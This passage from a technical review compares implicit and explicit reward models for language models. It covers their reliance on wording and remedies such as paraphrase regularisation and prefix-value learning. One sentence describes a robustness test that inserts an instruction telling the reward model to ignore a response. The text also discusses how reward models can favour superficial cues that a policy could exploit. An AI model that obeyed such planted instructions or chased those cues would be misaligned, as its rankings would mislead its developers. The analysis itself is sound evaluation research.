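The implicit models were ahead on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Mathematics and code make up half of the average, and Razin and colleagues also found that implicit models trained on chat had an advantage in these areas. Liu and colleagues don't break this comparison down by domain or style, so it is unclear whether the implicit models were better at resisting style or at judging mathematics and code. A lead on the normal chat pairs as well would be harder to reconcile with the token account, because those responses are new to both models and have matching styles.

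The last column shows how much the reference model can matter. Without it, the reward is the log probability of the whole response, which falls with every additional token. A detailed chat response in RM-Bench is about ten times as long as a short one, so length can outweigh every other difference between them. The reference model's log probability also falls with length, so most of this penalty cancels when the reward is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Razin and colleagues saw little change without a reference model, but they left it out during both training and testing. Liu and colleagues removed it only for the test.

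RM-Bench thus narrows the contrast between the two types of reward model to token identity, but doesn't refute it. The Persona experiment supports this narrower claim most directly. A hidden representation can encode length, formatting and language regardless of the specific words used, and an explicit head can learn to reward them. Replacing an implicit reward model with an explicit one may therefore make rankings more stable under new wording, but a long, well-formatted wrong answer will probably still score higher than a short correct one.

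## Ways to make rewards depend less on wording

How to reduce a reward model's reliance on wording depends on the type of model. In an explicit model, the remedy must keep the reward head from using the information about wording in the hidden representation. In an implicit model, the remedy must also counteract the reward formula's own dependence on the response's tokens.

### Paraphrase regularisation

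Wu and colleagues trained an explicit reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar rewards. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates individual responses instead of comparing two, so the model learns to predict a score $s$. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response $y$, and the loss for one example became

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

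The first term fits the score, and the second penalises any difference between the two rewards. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10.

In an explicit model, the penalty equals $\alpha\,\langle u,\,h_{x,y}-h_{x,\tilde y}\rangle^2$, so it grows if the head puts weight on a direction in which paraphrasing moves the representation. Take the earlier two-number representations, with agreement first and formality second, and suppose a formal reply at (1, 1) has a score of 1. Gradient descent from zero fits this score with $u=(0.5,\,0.5)$, which gives a casual paraphrase at (1, −1) a reward of 0. With the penalty, the loss reaches zero only at $u=(1,\,0)$, which gives both replies a reward of 1.

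A simpler method is data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another response with the same score. Writing $\tilde r$ for the reward of the paraphrase, we can rearrange its loss as

$$(r-s)^2+(\tilde r-s)^2=2\Big(\frac{r+\tilde r}{2}-s\Big)^2+\frac12\,(r-\tilde r)^2$$

Data augmentation therefore includes the same penalty, but with a weight of one quarter instead of ten relative to the term that fits the score.

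Wu and colleagues tested the models on reWordBench. The table compares standard training with the regularised version (standard → regularised), with accuracies in per cent and drops in percentage points:

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
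| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The last column is the most encouraging because the model was trained only on paraphrases. One of the other transformations puts the chosen response before the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. This has little to do with paraphrasing, yet the drop it caused shrank as $\alpha$ increased.

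On paraphrases themselves the gain is doubtful. The regularised model started from a lower accuracy on the original pairs in all four parts, so it had less to lose. Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives a rough accuracy on paraphrased pairs:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard | Data augmentation | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Chat Hard | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
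| Safety | 72.8 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| Reasoning | 81.7 | 80.3 | 79.4 |

The regularised model ranked paraphrased pairs better than the standard model in two of the four parts and worse in the other two. Data augmentation did slightly better than regularisation in all four. Regularisation did better over all transformations together, so it seems to make the model more resistant to disturbances in general rather than better at understanding reworded text.

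The regularised model also selected better outputs. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses per prompt, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the regularised model's choice better than the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. The advantage persisted when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on the selected responses, and controlling for length did not change the overall result. The evidence would be more convincing with human judges or a different language model as judge, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases for training.

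These experiments don't include an implicit model, but the one-token theory suggests that the penalty would extend rewards only to words that appear in the paraphrases. If "certainly" is the paraphrase of "yes", the penalty ties their log ratios together, so "certainly" gains reward along with "yes", but "absolutely" wouldn't unless it also appeared in a paraphrase. An explicit head can learn to ignore a whole direction from a few examples, whereas an implicit model with fixed representations would need paraphrases that cover the vocabulary.

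### Removing the log-softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes removing the softmax and the logarithm from the implicit reward formula, so that the reward adds up the tokens' raw scores instead of their log probabilities. The paper reports that this makes the implicit reward model more effective, and suggests that it could improve PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that relies on implicit rewards. Its argument concerns large vocabularies with many rare tokens, not robustness to paraphrase.

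The consequences for paraphrase follow from the same assumptions that Razin and colleagues used for their update equation. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose that the new reward is

$$r_{\text{score}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\Big(\langle U_{y_k},h_{x,y_{<k}}\rangle-\langle U^{\text{ref}}_{y_k},h^{\text{ref}}_{x,y_{<k}}\rangle\Big)$$

where the second inner product is the reference model's score for the same token. With fixed representations, the gradient for the row of a token $w$ is $\beta$ times the sum of the representations at the positions where $w$ occurs. Rows of tokens that don't occur in the response have no gradient, because no softmax connects them to the others. The coefficient in the update equation therefore shrinks to

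$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]$$

Here are the coefficients from the earlier examples with and without the log-softmax:

| Unseen token | Token of the chosen response | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" | "yes" | −0.44 | 0 |
| "excellent" | "great" | −0.42 | 0 |
| "purple" | "great" | −0.12 | 0 |
| "great" | "great" | +0.58 | 1 |

Without the log-softmax, training on "great" no longer lowers the reward of "excellent" more than that of "purple". But it doesn't raise the reward of "excellent" either, so the model still learns nothing about a word from training on its synonym. The model also can't rank two responses of any length if neither contains a token from the training responses, because their rewards never change. With the log-softmax, such a tie was guaranteed only for one-token responses.

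The new reward thus avoids one harmful effect of token dependence, but it depends more purely on shared tokens. A response gains reward only through tokens it shares with chosen responses in similar contexts, and loses reward only through tokens it shares with rejected ones. As before, training the whole network could weaken this dependence.

Rerunning the Persona experiment without the softmax could test the derivation. If the implicit models failed because raising one token's probability in the softmax lowers the probability of its synonyms, their accuracy should rise from 0.02 towards 0.5 or higher. If they failed because the paraphrased chosen responses begin with "My", like half of the original rejected ones, much of the failure should remain, because the responses would still share that token.

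Without the softmax, the reward is computed from raw scores instead of log probabilities, so the derivation of DPO no longer applies to it. This may not matter to someone who only wants a reward model, but someone who runs DPO to get a better language model would lose the guarantee that fitting the reward also improves the language model.

### Regularising the hidden states

Explicit reward models depend on good representations, and preference training can damage them. The gradient of $\langle u,h\rangle$ with respect to $h$ is $u$, so if representations could move freely, each training step would push the chosen response's representation along $u$ and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Distinctions that the training pairs don't require may disappear, even if they are needed to score new responses.

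*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the language model's unembedding matrix alongside the reward head and adds a text-generation loss. This loss trains the hidden states to remain useful for predicting text while the head learns to compute rewards from them. Hong and colleagues' cross-lingual results also suggest that preserving representations helps reward models generalise, since the best-preserved representations transferred best.

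However, a text-generation loss preserves information about wording and style as well as meaning, and doesn't determine which of these the reward head uses. The rankings of GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a reward model built with this method, almost completely reversed when Wu and colleagues added contradictory comments to programs, so preserving representations doesn't guarantee robustness.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalisation to hidden states whose lengths vary too much, since a very long vector can produce an extreme reward. It proposes a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. This restrains the size of the rewards, but a model can still base them on wording. For example, a model that gives every formal reply +1 and every casual reply −1 satisfies the penalty whenever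 a batch contains equal numbers of each. The penalty will therefore probably help more with unstable rewards than with reliance on a superficial cue.

### Prefix-value learning

An implicit reward is a sum of per-token terms, and ordinary training constrains only the total. If the total for a two-token response should be 2, the terms can be 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The split may reflect formatting or some other accidental pattern, which matters when developers use the terms to judge individual steps of a solution.

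*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* keeps the log ratio but trains it on every unfinished response. The first $t$ tokens of a solution get the score

$$v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

The loss at each position is $-\ln\sigma(v_t-m)$ if the complete solution reaches the correct answer and $-\ln\sigma(-v_t-m)$ if it doesn't, where $v_t$ is the score at position $t$ and $m$ is a positive margin. An automatic check of the final answer determines the label. Correct early steps in a failed solution are therefore also labelled "incorrect", but over many solutions the score should come to indicate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer.

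The method was tested on four small and medium-sized language models. Best-of-N selection used solutions from the same language model that had written the training data. ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in reasoning, used solutions in a different format. The training solutions mark their steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, and those in ProcessBench don't. The table gives average best-of-N accuracy and average F1 on ProcessBench (F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model does well on both of two measures). Q-RM is an explicit reward model:

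| Starting model | Best-of-N: DPO | Best-of-N: prefix-value | Best-of-N: Q-RM | ProcessBench: DPO | ProcessBench: prefix-value | ProcessBench: Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

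Prefix-value learning made little difference to the choice between complete solutions but improved error location on ProcessBench by 3 to 11 points. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* interprets this as better robustness to a change of format. But ProcessBench also requires judging unfinished solutions, which the DPO model never learned to do, so learning this skill could account for the whole gain. Rewriting the ProcessBench solutions in the training format would separate the two explanations. Neither test includes paraphrased or translated responses.

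There is also little reason to expect the reliance on tokens to disappear. The score still consists of token log ratios, so the coefficients $\rho$ from the update equation remain and only their weights change. Those weights favour the beginning of a response. In a 100-token solution, the first token contributes to all 100 scores, while the last contributes only to the final score, with a weight of 1/100. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the first token's log ratio therefore has about 500 times as much influence on the loss as the last one's. A cue in the opening words, such as "My" in the Persona experiment, could become more influential.

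The method helped reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 14.5% when the reward came only from the automatic check. Adding the DPO reward lowered it to 14.0%, while adding the prefix-value reward raised it to 16.3%. The prefix-value reward also gave better results than the DPO reward with the other three models.

### Reward margins and the choice of type

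Switching from an implicit to an explicit reward model helps, at least with new wording. But anyone who has run DPO already has an implicit model, which needs no added head. An implicit model can also score every possible next token in a single pass, which an explicit model can't do, and it ranked programs more accurately in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

Explicit models have a further advantage that accuracy doesn't show. Razin and colleagues measured the reward margin, the absolute difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. They divided it by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on the test set, so that multiplying all rewards by ten would make no difference:

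| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | in-distribution | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | token-level shift | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | domain shift | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | in-distribution | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | token-level shift | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A model can have a larger margin but lower accuracy, as the explicit model did in the third row. The scaling also makes the margin depend on how much rewards vary between prompts, and that variation doesn't help to choose a response. If rewards roughly follow a normal distribution, a margin of 1.01 implies that about 80% of their variance is between responses to the same prompt, and a margin of 0.81 implies only about half.

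Margins matter for reinforcement learning because it moves probability towards responses with above-average reward. Suppose for simplicity that a language model has a separate adjustable score for every complete response and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the model's responses to that prompt. If all likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and training hardly moves, even if the tiny differences rank the responses perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is half the expected squared margin between two responses $y$ and $y'$ that the language model itself generates:

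$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. They showed that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. The result holds for ordinary language models, though it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

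Their experiments support the theory. They trained Pythia-2.8B with seven rewards, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard of quality. One was ArmoRM's own reward with smaller gaps between responses but the same ranking. It had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on UltraFeedback responses and that gain was −0.51, though the sign is negative partly because that artificial reward was included. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

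A reward model needs accuracy as well as variance. Of four publicly available reward models that Razin, Wang and colleagues also tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and the reward it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise to match.

It is uncertain how much the larger margins of explicit models would speed up training. If the squared margins differ as much as the margins of 1.01 and 0.81 suggest, the explicit model's variance is about 55% higher, and the lower bound on training time is only about 16% longer for the implicit model. Actual training times could differ by more or less than that. The margins also come from pairs in existing datasets, whereas the theorem concerns responses that the language model writes during training, and these may be more alike. The margin doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the responses are ranked.

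Making a reward model ignore wording can itself reduce the variance of the rewards. If a language model's responses to a prompt are mostly rewordings of one answer, a reward that depends only on meaning gives those rewordings the same score. Reinforcement learning then gets almost no signal from that prompt until the language model produces a different answer. A reward that responds to wording would still provide a signal, but it would train the language model towards higher-scoring phrases instead of better answers.
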